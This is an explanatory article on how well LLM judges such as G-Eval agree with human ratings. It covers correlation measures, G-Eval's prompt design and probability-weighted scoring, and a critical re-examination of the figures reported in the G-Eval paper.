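# How well LLM judges such as G-Eval match human ratings, and why they can miss new kinds of failure

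## What is an LLM judge, and what was it meant to replace?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score, label or compare texts against stated criteria. Most of these texts, such as summaries, translations and chatbot replies, come from other language models. Developers use LLM judges to test whether a new version of a system beats the old one, and researchers use them to rank systems. G-Eval, an influential early example from a team at Microsoft (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to fill in a scoring form for summaries and dialogue replies. The resulting scores followed human ratings more closely than earlier automatic measures had.

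The LLM judge took over work that was previously done by counting the words a text shares with a reference answer and by asking people to rate the text.

### Many good answers and no answer key

There are many good ways to translate a sentence or summarise an article, so the results can't be marked against an answer key like a multiple-choice test. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues tried to address this problem for machine translation by collecting several professional translations of each sentence and measuring how close the machine's version came to any of them.

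BLEU compares a machine translation with a reference translation by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it computes the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is too short. A repeated n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 instead of 2/7 for single words against the reference "The cat is on the mat". ROUGE, the usual counterpart for summaries, mostly measures the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary contains.

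*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". The paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" shares one of its four words with the reference, and no pair of neighbouring words. "People like visiting places abroad" shares two of its five words and the pair "people like". BLEU therefore gives the sentence about travel the higher score. A ROUGE-style count of the reference's words does too, finding two of the four in the travel sentence and one in the paraphrase. The paper's own metric compares numerical representations of words in context, which handles paraphrase better but still needs a reference.

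Papineni and colleagues knew about this. They note that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that BLEU only has to match human judgement on average over a whole test set, where such differences in wording cancel out between systems. This argument is reasonable for translation if the systems paraphrase to about the same degree. But the wording of the references matters a good deal even in translation. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that scores fell sharply when the references were paraphrases of the usual ones, while correlation with human judgement rose. The argument is much weaker for chatbot replies, because two good replies to the same message may share hardly any words. Liu and colleagues say that BLEU and ROUGE match human judgement least well on creative and open-ended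 tasks.

So human ratings remained the standard. If the aim is text that readers find useful, their opinions measure it almost directly, and they can recognise a good answer that nobody wrote down in advance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call human evaluation the gold standard but also "exceptionally slow and costly".

Human raters also disagree with each other. Papineni and colleagues had ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rate the same translations into English. The English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, clearly preferred one of the two human translators, while the Chinese speakers showed no clear preference. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbot answers. Two raters picked the same answer 81% of the time when neither called a tie,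 and agreed 63% of the time with ties included. Liu and colleagues cite even lower agreement among annotators who compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. Their agreement was 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic score cannot match two people who disagree, which limits how closely it can match human ratings.

### The forms of judging

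An LLM judge gets a prompt containing the task, the text to assess and the criteria, and returns a score or a verdict, often with reasons. In single-answer grading, or pointwise scoring, it gets one text and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge has to write an analysis and then give a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

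Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and grading each answer on its own. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 systems make 4,950, whereas grading 100 systems takes 100 scores per question. But grading may miss subtle differences between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

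Both forms work with or without a reference answer. G-Eval works without one, so it can be used on new tasks for which nobody has written references. Where an answer is plainly right or wrong, a reference can help a lot. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem itself before grading cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then adding that solution to the grading prompt, cut it to 3. The test was tiny, but it showed that GPT-4 could wrongly grade problems it was able to solve, because the answers in front of it misled it. Unlike BLEU, an LLM judge can compare an answer's content with the reference, so a correct answer in other words need not lose marks.

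### Checking the judge against people

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up for natural language generation (NLG). Several systems each produce an output for each of many inputs. People and the evaluator both score every output, and a correlation coefficient measures how well their scores agree. By convention, researchers treat the human scores as correct.

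The three most common coefficients all run from -1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order matters. Kendall's τ is based on whether the human and the judge put each pair of outputs in the same order.

Suppose a person and an LLM judge score five summaries on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Human score | Judge score | Human rank | Judge rank | Squared rank difference |
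|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 3.0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences d² add up to 6. When there are no ties, Spearman's formula for n outputs gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

For Kendall's τ, five summaries make ten pairs. The human and the judge order eight of them alike and two oppositely (C against E, and D against E), so

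$$\tau = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6$$

Pearson's r on the raw scores is about 0.77. The correlation for the same judge on the same texts can therefore be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.77 depending on the coefficient, so a τ from one paper is not comparable with a ρ from another.

The two rank measures also weigh mistakes differently. A second judge might swap two pairs of neighbours, A with B and D with E. Its τ would again be 0.6, because two pairs are again in the wrong order, but its ρ would rise to 0.8, because no summary is more than one place off. Spearman's ρ squares these distances, so it penalises the first judge more for moving the worst summary up to third place.

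Ties complicate the use of Kendall's τ with LLM judges, which tend to score in whole numbers. If the first judge rounds its scores to 4, 4, 3, 2 and 3, it no longer separates A from B or C from E. The common variant of Kendall's measure, τ_b, adjusts for ties by shrinking the denominator, here to √(10 × 8), which gives (7 − 1)/8.94, or 0.67. Rounding has raised the judge's τ even though its scores are now less informative. Liu and colleagues warn of this effect in their own results.

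The coefficients r, ρ and τ all stay the same if a judge scores every text one point too high. This error doesn't affect rankings, but if someone rejects every text below a 3, texts that should have scored a 2 will pass.

When the judge returns labels such as "A is better" instead of scores, the simplest measure is the percentage of matching verdicts. Some matches happen by luck, however, so researchers often use kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

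$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual version, estimates p_e from how often each rater uses each label. Zheng and colleagues list simpler baselines for random verdicts, 50% without ties and 33% with them. Using these as p_e, the 81% agreement between their human raters without ties becomes 0.62, and the 63% with ties becomes about 0.45. A judge's kappa is specific to the texts it was measured on. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked LLM judges by kappa on three benchmarks and found that the order changed from one benchmark to the next.

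### Single outputs and system averages

A correlation also depends on which scores the researcher compares. SummEval, a widely used collection of human-rated news summaries, covers 16 summarisation systems and 100 articles. A researcher can correlate human and automatic scores across individual summaries, which is item-level correlation in the broad sense. For system-level correlation, the researcher averages each system's scores over the 100 articles and correlates the 16 pairs of averages. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) links each level to a claim that people cite metrics to support, either that one system is better than another or that one summary is better than another of the same text.

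The gap between the levels can be wide. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English in 2018, BLEU correlated with human judgement above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across single segments. Averaging explains most of this gap. If a judge's errors on single texts are random, they cancel over a hundred texts and the averages rank the systems correctly, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one system.

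Recent LLM judges show both patterns. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five of them re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The judges agreed poorly with the voters on single verdicts, with a median κ of 0.22. But when the verdicts were combined into a ranking of the nine chatbots, two of the judges reversed only two of the 36 pairs in the human ranking (τ = 0.89). GPT-6 Luna reversed 15 (τ = 0.17), and it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. The low κ may partly reflect the data, because each comparison has only one user's vote, and Han and Kim left out votes for a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted against it. That would not easily explain the spread in τ, since all five judges were compared with the same votes.

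*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that LLM evaluators with good item-level results do not always rank systems well.

Papers use the term "summary-level" correlation for different calculations. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, it means computing one correlation per article, across the systems, and averaging the results. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), it means pooling all the summaries into one list and computing a single correlation, while the per-article average is called "sample-level". Gao and colleagues count four such groupings, which combine with three correlation coefficients to give twelve measures. When they applied all twelve to 32 automatic metrics on SummEval, no two measures ranked the metrics identically. Changing the grouping affected the ranking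 more than changing the coefficient did. A reader therefore needs to know both the grouping and the coefficient to interpret a claim that a judge "correlates at 0.5 with humans".

### Rubrics and new failure modes

A judge's rubric is the set of written criteria it has to apply, often with a scale. For coherence, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scale from 1 to 5 and a short description, including that a summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". A rubric is fixed if its authors write it before seeing the outputs and do not revise it in response to them.

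A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, such as a summariser repeatedly attributing quotations to the wrong person. Rubric writers can plan for this mistake by adding a line about accuracy, and by having people rate summaries that contain it to check whether the judge's scores drop along with the human ratings. A new failure mode is one that appears in neither the rubric nor the human-rated data that researchers used to validate the judge.

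An LLM judge's correlation with human raters doesn't show how it would score a kind of failure that was absent from the rated outputs. For example, two driving examiners who mark the same hundred tests on a form written before mobile phones may agree almost perfectly. If a later driver reads messages at the wheel, which nobody did in those hundred tests, one examiner might fail him for careless driving while the other passes him because the form has no line for it. Their earlier agreement doesn't show which examiner would fail him.

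## How does G-Eval turn a written criterion into a score?

G-Eval scores one text on one criterion at a time. To rate a news summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, a user runs it four times, with a different prompt for each criterion. In each run, the model fills in a number on a short form, and a formula turns the model's probabilities for the possible numbers into a decimal score.

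### The coherence prompt

The prompt opens with a task introduction telling the model it will get one summary of a news article and has to rate it on one metric. Liu and colleagues seem to have taken some of the wording, such as "keep this document open while reviewing", from instructions for human annotators.

The criterion and its 1-to-5 scale come next. The prompt defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and quotes a question from the Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations of summarisation systems. A coherent summary has to be well structured and not just a heap of related information. The prompt doesn't define a 2 or a 4, so the model has to infer what they mean. The prompt for scoring engagement in dialogue replies defines all three points of its scale, from "generic and dull" at 1 to very interesting at 3.

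The prompt's scale and definition of the criterion should match those the human raters used. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that the fluency prompt released with G-Eval used a scale from 1 to 3, while SummEval's raters had used 1 to 5. The prompt also defined fluency differently. The shorter scale mainly adds ties, but a different definition can change which summaries score highest.

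### Instructions the model writes for itself

To get the evaluation steps, Liu and colleagues add the line "Evaluation Steps:" after the criterion and let the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check whether it covers the main topic and key points in a clear and logical order.
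3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

These steps then become part of the prompt for every summary. Liu and colleagues call them an "auto chain-of-thought", which is confusing because a chain of thought is usually the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer, such as the intermediate calculations in a math problem. Here the model sees only the task introduction and the criterion when it writes the steps, not any article or summary, so they are general instructions and can't contain findings about a particular text.

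Chiang and Lee say the steps often merely paraphrase the criterion. In the fluency prompt they used, the steps are to read the summary, rate its fluency by the criteria and provide the rating.

The steps can also change the criterion. In step 2, the model checks whether a summary covers the article's key points, which isn't part of the definition of coherence above. That belongs under relevance, which SummEval defines as the selection of important content. A well-organised summary of a minor detail could therefore lose marks for coherence, although SummEval's human raters never saw step 2. The steps can contain mistakes too. A figure in the May 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues shows step 3 with a scale from 1 to 10 on which 5 is the highest score, an error the published version corrects. Each criterion needs only one set of steps, so a person can easily read them before using them.

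### A form with room only for a score

After the steps, the prompt gives the article and the summary. It ends with the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the word "Coherence" followed by a colon, so the obvious continuation is a digit.

The model therefore never writes down the article's main topic or key points, despite the instructions in steps 1 and 2 to identify them. Any analysis of the text happens inside the computation that produces the digit, so there is no written reasoning to check. In the prompt for engaging replies, one generated step is to explain the rating briefly with reference to the response, but the form has no room for an explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps can help to explain the results. However, a good summary and a bad one get the same steps, so the steps explain the general procedure at best.

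The paper's prompt for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that the source text doesn't support, is even simpler. It is a question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency, with no evaluation steps or rating scale.

Other forms do make the model discuss the text. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT either analyse the summary and then rate it, or rate it and then explain the rating. With either form, its ratings followed human ratings at least as closely as when it gave only a score, and often more closely. This is odd when the rating comes first, because a model generates text from left to right and the rating can't depend on a later explanation. Chiang and Lee guess that when the prompt asks for an explanation, the model tends to choose a rating that is easier to explain. *G-VEval* (2024), a judge for image and video captions, has GPT-4o give a detailed reason and then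 a whole-number score from 0 to 100.

### From whole numbers to a weighted average

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible token. When it reaches the blank on the form, most of the probability should be on the digits 1 to 5.

The simplest method is to take the digit the model outputs, but Liu and colleagues noticed two problems. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores vary little and may correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also tend to output whole numbers even when explicitly prompted for decimals, so many texts get the same score.

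Their solution is to weight each possible score by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the scale, and p(sᵢ) is the model's probability for each. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for two summaries:

| Summary | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.8 |
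| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.2 |

Both summaries would get a 3 if only the most likely digit counted. Their weighted scores differ because the model's second most likely digit is 2 for A and 4 for B. For A, the weighted score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8.

The average doesn't show how the probability is spread, since an even split between 1 and 5 gives the same 3 as putting all the probability on 3. The probabilities describe only the model, so a probability of 0.6 for the score 3 doesn't mean that 60% of human raters would choose it. If a tenth of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, the weighted sum comes out a tenth too low unless the program divides it by the remaining 0.9.

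*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared this kind of average with the single most likely judgement across a range of models and settings. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, which seems to contradict Chiang and Lee. One possible explanation is that after writing an analysis, a model puts nearly all its probability on one digit, which leaves little spread to average. Chiang and Lee averaged the ratings from 20 separate responses, and separate analyses can lead to different ratings.

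### Sampling GPT-4 twenty times

Liu and colleagues could read GPT-3.5's token probabilities, but OpenAI didn't provide them for GPT-4 at the time. So they had GPT-4 fill in each form 20 times and estimated the probability of each score from the share of answers that gave it. They set temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and top_p, which can cut off unlikely ones, both to 1. These settings leave the model's own probabilities unchanged.

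With this workaround, the weighted score is just the ordinary average of 20 ratings. If GPT-4 gives summary A a 2 six times, a 3 twelve times and a 4 twice, the average is 56/20, or 2.8. Another 20 samples might give 2.65 or 2.95. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3(2-2.8)^2 + 0.6(3-2.8)^2 + 0.1(4-2.8)^2}{20}} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.13$$

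The standard error is the same for B, and about 0.19 for the difference between the two. Since the true difference is 0.4, 20 samples of each will fail to put B ahead only about one time in 40. But if the true scores were 2.9 and 3.0 with the same spread, the order would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Ties are also still possible, because an average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05.

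Chiang and Lee found that their results changed little with the number of samples, as long as there were at least five. With five samples, the standard error in the example would be 0.27. Errors of this size have little effect on a correlation over SummEval's 1,600 summaries, many of which differ widely in quality, but they could change which of two similar summaries scores higher.

At a temperature of 0.3, sampling would favour the digit 3 so strongly that A and B would average about 2.91 and 3.09, less than half the original gap. This may be why, when Chiang and Lee used ChatGPT with G-Eval's form, its Pearson correlation with human ratings of coherence fell from 0.45 at a temperature of 1 to 0.36 at 0.3.

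### Two other ways to use a model's probabilities

G-Eval uses the probability of a rating. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, used the probability of the text itself. Their coherence prompt is an instruction to generate a coherent summary, followed by the article, the abbreviation "Tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") and the summary they want to score. The model doesn't generate anything. It only computes how likely it would have been to write this summary:

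$$\text{GPTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T)$$

In this formula, h₁ to hₘ are the summary's tokens, and h with the subscript "<t" means the tokens before position t. T is the prompt with the article, and the weights w are equal for all tokens. With weights of 1, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 would score log 0.04, or about −3.2. Scores closer to zero are better.

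Fu and colleagues assume that a model told to write a coherent summary will assign a higher probability to coherent summaries than to incoherent ones. This is plausible, but a rare name or an unusual phrase also lowers a summary's probability without making it less coherent. For dialogue, they used yes/no questions instead, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting.

UniEval, the evaluator that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built, uses yes/no questions throughout. For coherence, the question is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" and the score is

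$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.2, the summary scores 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. This is the same as G-Eval's weighted average on a two-point scale of 0 and 1, with the division included to adjust for probability given to tokens other than "Yes" and "No".

The bigger difference is that Zhong and colleagues trained their model to evaluate text. They started from T5, a much smaller language model than GPT-4, and first trained it on about 185,000 yes/no examples from related tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. They then trained it on 30,000 artificial examples for each criterion, half good and half bad, without human scores. They used reference summaries as the good examples and altered them with simple rules to make the bad ones. To make a summary incoherent, a program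 replaced one of its sentences with a sentence from a similar summary. To make a summary inconsistent with its article, the program changed numbers or names, or swapped words for their opposites.

UniEval therefore learned to detect incoherence largely from misplaced sentences. Zhong and colleagues found that it could also score text on some criteria it hadn't trained on if they changed the question. With G-Eval, changing the criterion only requires changing the prompt, and the definition can be any length.

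### Using G-Eval with other models

The introduction, criterion, steps and form are ordinary text, so they can go into a prompt for any model that follows instructions well. In 2023, Chiang and Lee found that falcon-40b-instruct, then the best open model on a popular leaderboard, couldn't follow the rating instructions very well. The original prompts are about news articles, so the wording may need changes for other kinds of text. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* describes a later version with more general prompts and better code for extracting the score from the model's reply.

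The weighting needs either token probabilities or repeated sampling. Liu and colleagues used sampling with GPT-4, so the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is too strict when it lists access to token probabilities as a condition for using G-Eval with other models. Sampling works for G-Eval because the form has only a few possible answers. It wouldn't work for GPTScore. If each token of a 60-token summary had a probability of 0.5, the model would write that exact summary about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

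If a provider offers neither token probabilities nor control over sampling, a user may get only a single whole-number score for each summary, which makes ties more likely. Models that reason before every answer will probably reason about the summary even if the form has room only for a score. The probabilities of the possible scores then depend on what the model happened to write in that attempt. Averaging over several attempts would capture more of the model's uncertainty, but the user would pay for the reasoning each time.

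## How closely did G-Eval agree with human raters?

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on three collections of human-rated texts. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval's scores followed the human ratings more closely on average than those of any earlier metric they tried. But its lead over UniEval, the best of the earlier metrics, is less consistent than it appears from the averages. Some of the printed averages also don't match the numbers they should summarise.

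### What people rated

SummEval's 1,600 summaries cover articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, relevance, consistency (factual agreement with the article) and fluency (the quality of individual sentences).

Even experts can differ by two points on a five-point scale when rating the same summary. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example based on an article about the pundit Paul Merson criticising Andros Townsend, a footballer who came on as a late substitute. In the summary, Merson is the substitute, and Townsend "scored the Tottenham midfielder in the 89th minute". All three experts gave the summary a 1 for consistency, but their fluency scores were 4, 2 and 3.

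In the diagram Liu and colleagues use to explain G-Eval, what appears to be the same summary has a coherence score of 2.59, while the experts' average was 1.33. If the gap were the same for every summary, it would not affect the correlation.

Topical-Chat consists of conversational replies from systems that were each given an interesting fact to use. People judged whether each reply was natural, kept to the context, was interesting and used the fact. Zhong and colleagues renamed these criteria naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, and Liu and colleagues kept those names.

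QAGS covers only factual consistency. Annotators read an article and one sentence from a summary, then marked the sentence as faithful to the article or not. Half of the test set uses CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries mostly copy phrases from the source. The other half uses XSum, a news dataset whose summaries rephrase the source much more, which makes errors harder to spot by comparing words.

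### Results against earlier metrics

The table gives the correlations as Liu and colleagues reported them. The SummEval and Topical-Chat figures are averages over four criteria. BARTScore is similar to GPTScore but uses a small language model called BART. Liu and colleagues did not test it on Topical-Chat.

| Evaluator | SummEval ρ | Topical-Chat r | Topical-Chat ρ | QAGS-CNN r | QAGS-CNN ρ | QAGS-XSum r | QAGS-XSum ρ |
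|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.024 | −0.011 |
| BARTScore | 0.385 | – | – | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.184 | 0.159 |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.417 | 0.682 | 0.662 | 0.461 | 0.488 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.211 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.685 | 0.558 | 0.537 |

Liu and colleagues call their SummEval figures "summary-level" correlations, a term with more than one meaning. Their ROUGE values match those in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which calculates a correlation for each article and then averages them. The figures therefore measure how well G-Eval ranks different summaries of the same article.

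ROUGE is far behind everywhere. Its correlation on QAGS-XSum is about zero, which makes sense for summaries that reuse few of the source's phrases.

The comparison with UniEval is closer. On SummEval, GPT-4's biggest lead is in relevance, at 0.547 against 0.426. In coherence, it leads by only 0.582 to 0.575. The G-Eval paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to know whether that 0.007 gap would hold for a different set of articles.

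On QAGS-CNN, BARTScore and UniEval both have a higher Pearson correlation with human ratings than G-Eval, and G-Eval with GPT-4 beats BARTScore in Spearman correlation by 0.005. G-Eval's advantage on QAGS comes almost entirely from XSum. BARTScore's correlation drops sharply there, and UniEval's drops much more than that of G-Eval with GPT-4.

### UniEval's scores on Topical-Chat

On Topical-Chat, G-Eval with GPT-4 correlated with human ratings much more strongly than UniEval by Spearman (0.588 against 0.417), but only slightly more strongly by Pearson (0.575 against 0.552). This mismatch is suspicious because both coefficients were calculated from the same scores.

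The table's labels are also inconsistent. The caption lists Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, but the column headings are r and ρ, and Liu and colleagues write in the text that they calculated Pearson and Spearman correlations. For ROUGE-L, BERTScore and several other metrics, the numbers match the Pearson and Spearman correlations in the UniEval paper, so the headings are right for those rows and the caption is wrong.

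UniEval's row does not match the figures Zhong and colleagues report for it, which are a Pearson correlation of 0.533 and a Spearman correlation of 0.577. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues put UniEval's Spearman and Kendall values in the Pearson and Spearman columns. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's ρ on the same data, and the second number in UniEval's row is about three quarters of the first for every criterion.

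With the figures from the UniEval paper, GPT-4's lead in Spearman shrinks from 0.171 to 0.011. The two evaluators then win two criteria each:

| Spearman's ρ on Topical-Chat | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, from its own paper | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

G-Eval's lead in Pearson correlation grows from 0.023 to 0.042. G-Eval probably still did slightly better than UniEval on dialogue, but the large difference in the printed table is most likely a mistake.

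### The average of 0.514

The best-known result in the G-Eval paper is a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings on SummEval, which appears in the abstract. This figure should be the average of the correlations for the four criteria, but in the published version those are 0.582 for coherence, 0.507 for consistency, 0.506 for fluency and 0.547 for relevance, which average 0.536.

Liu and colleagues reported a lower fluency correlation, 0.455, in their May 2023 preprint. With that figure, the four correlations average 0.523, which doesn't match the printed average of 0.514 either. The fluency correlation would have to be about 0.42 to produce 0.514, so the printed average may be left over from an earlier draft.

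The published paper doesn't explain why agreement on fluency improved, but the prompt may have changed. Between the two versions, τ for fluency rose from 0.378 to 0.455, a bigger increase than in ρ. Ties can raise τ, so this would fit a switch to the 1-to-3 scale in the released fluency prompt, but that is only a guess.

The averaging mistake slightly understated G-Eval's results, but G-Eval beats UniEval's 0.474 with any of the three averages. The mistake matters more for the ablations, in which Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure how much each contributes, because those differences are small enough for a wrong average to distort.

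### Which parts of G-Eval helped

The next table recalculates every average from the correlations for the four criteria.

| Version of G-Eval on SummEval | Preprint, recalculated | Published, recalculated | Published, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, complete | 0.523 | 0.536 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4, no probability weighting | 0.503 | 0.519 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4, no generated steps | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
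| GPT-4, bare prompt | – | 0.465 | 0.479 |
| GPT-3.5, complete | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.401 |
| GPT-3.5, no probability weighting | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.346 |

The printed averages for G-Eval without the weighting or the generated steps match the preprint's columns to within rounding. Liu and colleagues apparently updated the fluency results for publication but not these averages.

The choice of model made the biggest difference. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the average by 0.127 in the published version, while removing either the weighting or the steps lowered it by only about 0.016.

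The bare prompt asks GPT-4 to score the summary from 1 to 5 on the criterion, without the task introduction, the definition of the criterion or the generated steps. Using this prompt lowers the average by 0.071. The steps account for about 0.016 of this, so if the effects add up, the introduction and definition may together account for about 0.055. Liu and colleagues did not test them separately.

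With the bare prompt, GPT-4 also falls slightly behind UniEval, at 0.465 against 0.474, although the printed average of 0.479 puts it ahead. By the 0.465 figure, GPT-4 needed a description of the task and criterion to beat UniEval, a much smaller model trained for evaluation, but would have beaten it without the generated steps or the weighting.

The weighting helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4, raising GPT-3.5's average by 0.062. The weighting was also calculated differently for the two models, because GPT-4's probabilities were only estimates from 20 samples.

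GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 also depends on the task. On Topical-Chat the two models are about equal, and GPT-3.5 does better on engagingness and groundedness. But on QAGS-XSum, GPT-3.5's Pearson correlation with human ratings is 0.211, compared with 0.558 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues conclude that checking facts requires a more capable model than judging the other criteria does.

The evidence for G-Eval's generated evaluation steps is the weakest. Liu and colleagues say the steps help most with consistency and fluency. This is true for Kendall's τ, but Spearman's correlation rose more for coherence (0.018) than for consistency (0.014). Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with ChatGPT on SummEval and Topical-Chat, and tested whether the differences in Pearson's r were statistically significant. They found no consistent improvement. For every Topical-Chat criterion except groundedness,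 the difference was below 0.025 and not significant.

### ChatGPT with simpler prompts

Two other studies from early 2023 tested ChatGPT as a judge on SummEval without G-Eval's generated steps or weighting. In one, Wang and colleagues typed their prompts into the ChatGPT website in February and March. They asked for a score from 0 to 100 or for one to five stars, with or without a reference summary. Scores from the best of the four prompts, which used the 0-to-100 scale and no reference, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.425 with human ratings.

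Gao, Ruan and colleagues used a prompt of a few lines that asks for all four ratings at once. The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.419 for fluency to 0.561 for coherence and averaged 0.462. This is higher than G-Eval's average of 0.409 with GPT-3.5, although the models weren't identical.

Both studies describe ChatGPT as better than existing metrics on SummEval, but neither compared it with UniEval, whose average of 0.474 is higher than ChatGPT's in either study. All the ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 results are therefore below UniEval's, and only GPT-4 clearly exceeds it. This supports the conclusion from the ablations that G-Eval's success was due more to the model than to the procedure.

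When Gao, Ruan and colleagues added definitions of the criteria, average agreement with human raters hardly changed. It improved for consistency and relevance but got worse for fluency. Also adding step-by-step instructions from the original human evaluation lowered the average to 0.396. So the benefit that Liu and colleagues found from giving GPT-4 detailed instructions did not carry over to ChatGPT with a different prompt.

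For relevance, the same instructions lowered the correlation between ChatGPT's average scores for each system and the experts' from 0.901 to −0.079, but lowered the correlation within articles only from 0.433 to 0.396. It is hard to see how ChatGPT could still rank summaries of the same article moderately well but fail completely to rank the systems that wrote them. Gao, Ruan and colleagues treated invalid responses as missing, which may have distorted the averages, or there may be an error in the calculation.

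ChatGPT did not always outperform other metrics on other test sets. Both teams tried NewsRoom, another collection of rated news summaries, and got nearly the same average correlation for ChatGPT, about 0.50, while BARTScore reached 0.65. On QAGS, ChatGPT classified 85% of the CNN sentences correctly, the same as an older metric called DAE, but on XSum it scored 76% to DAE's 64%. G-Eval's results show a similar pattern.

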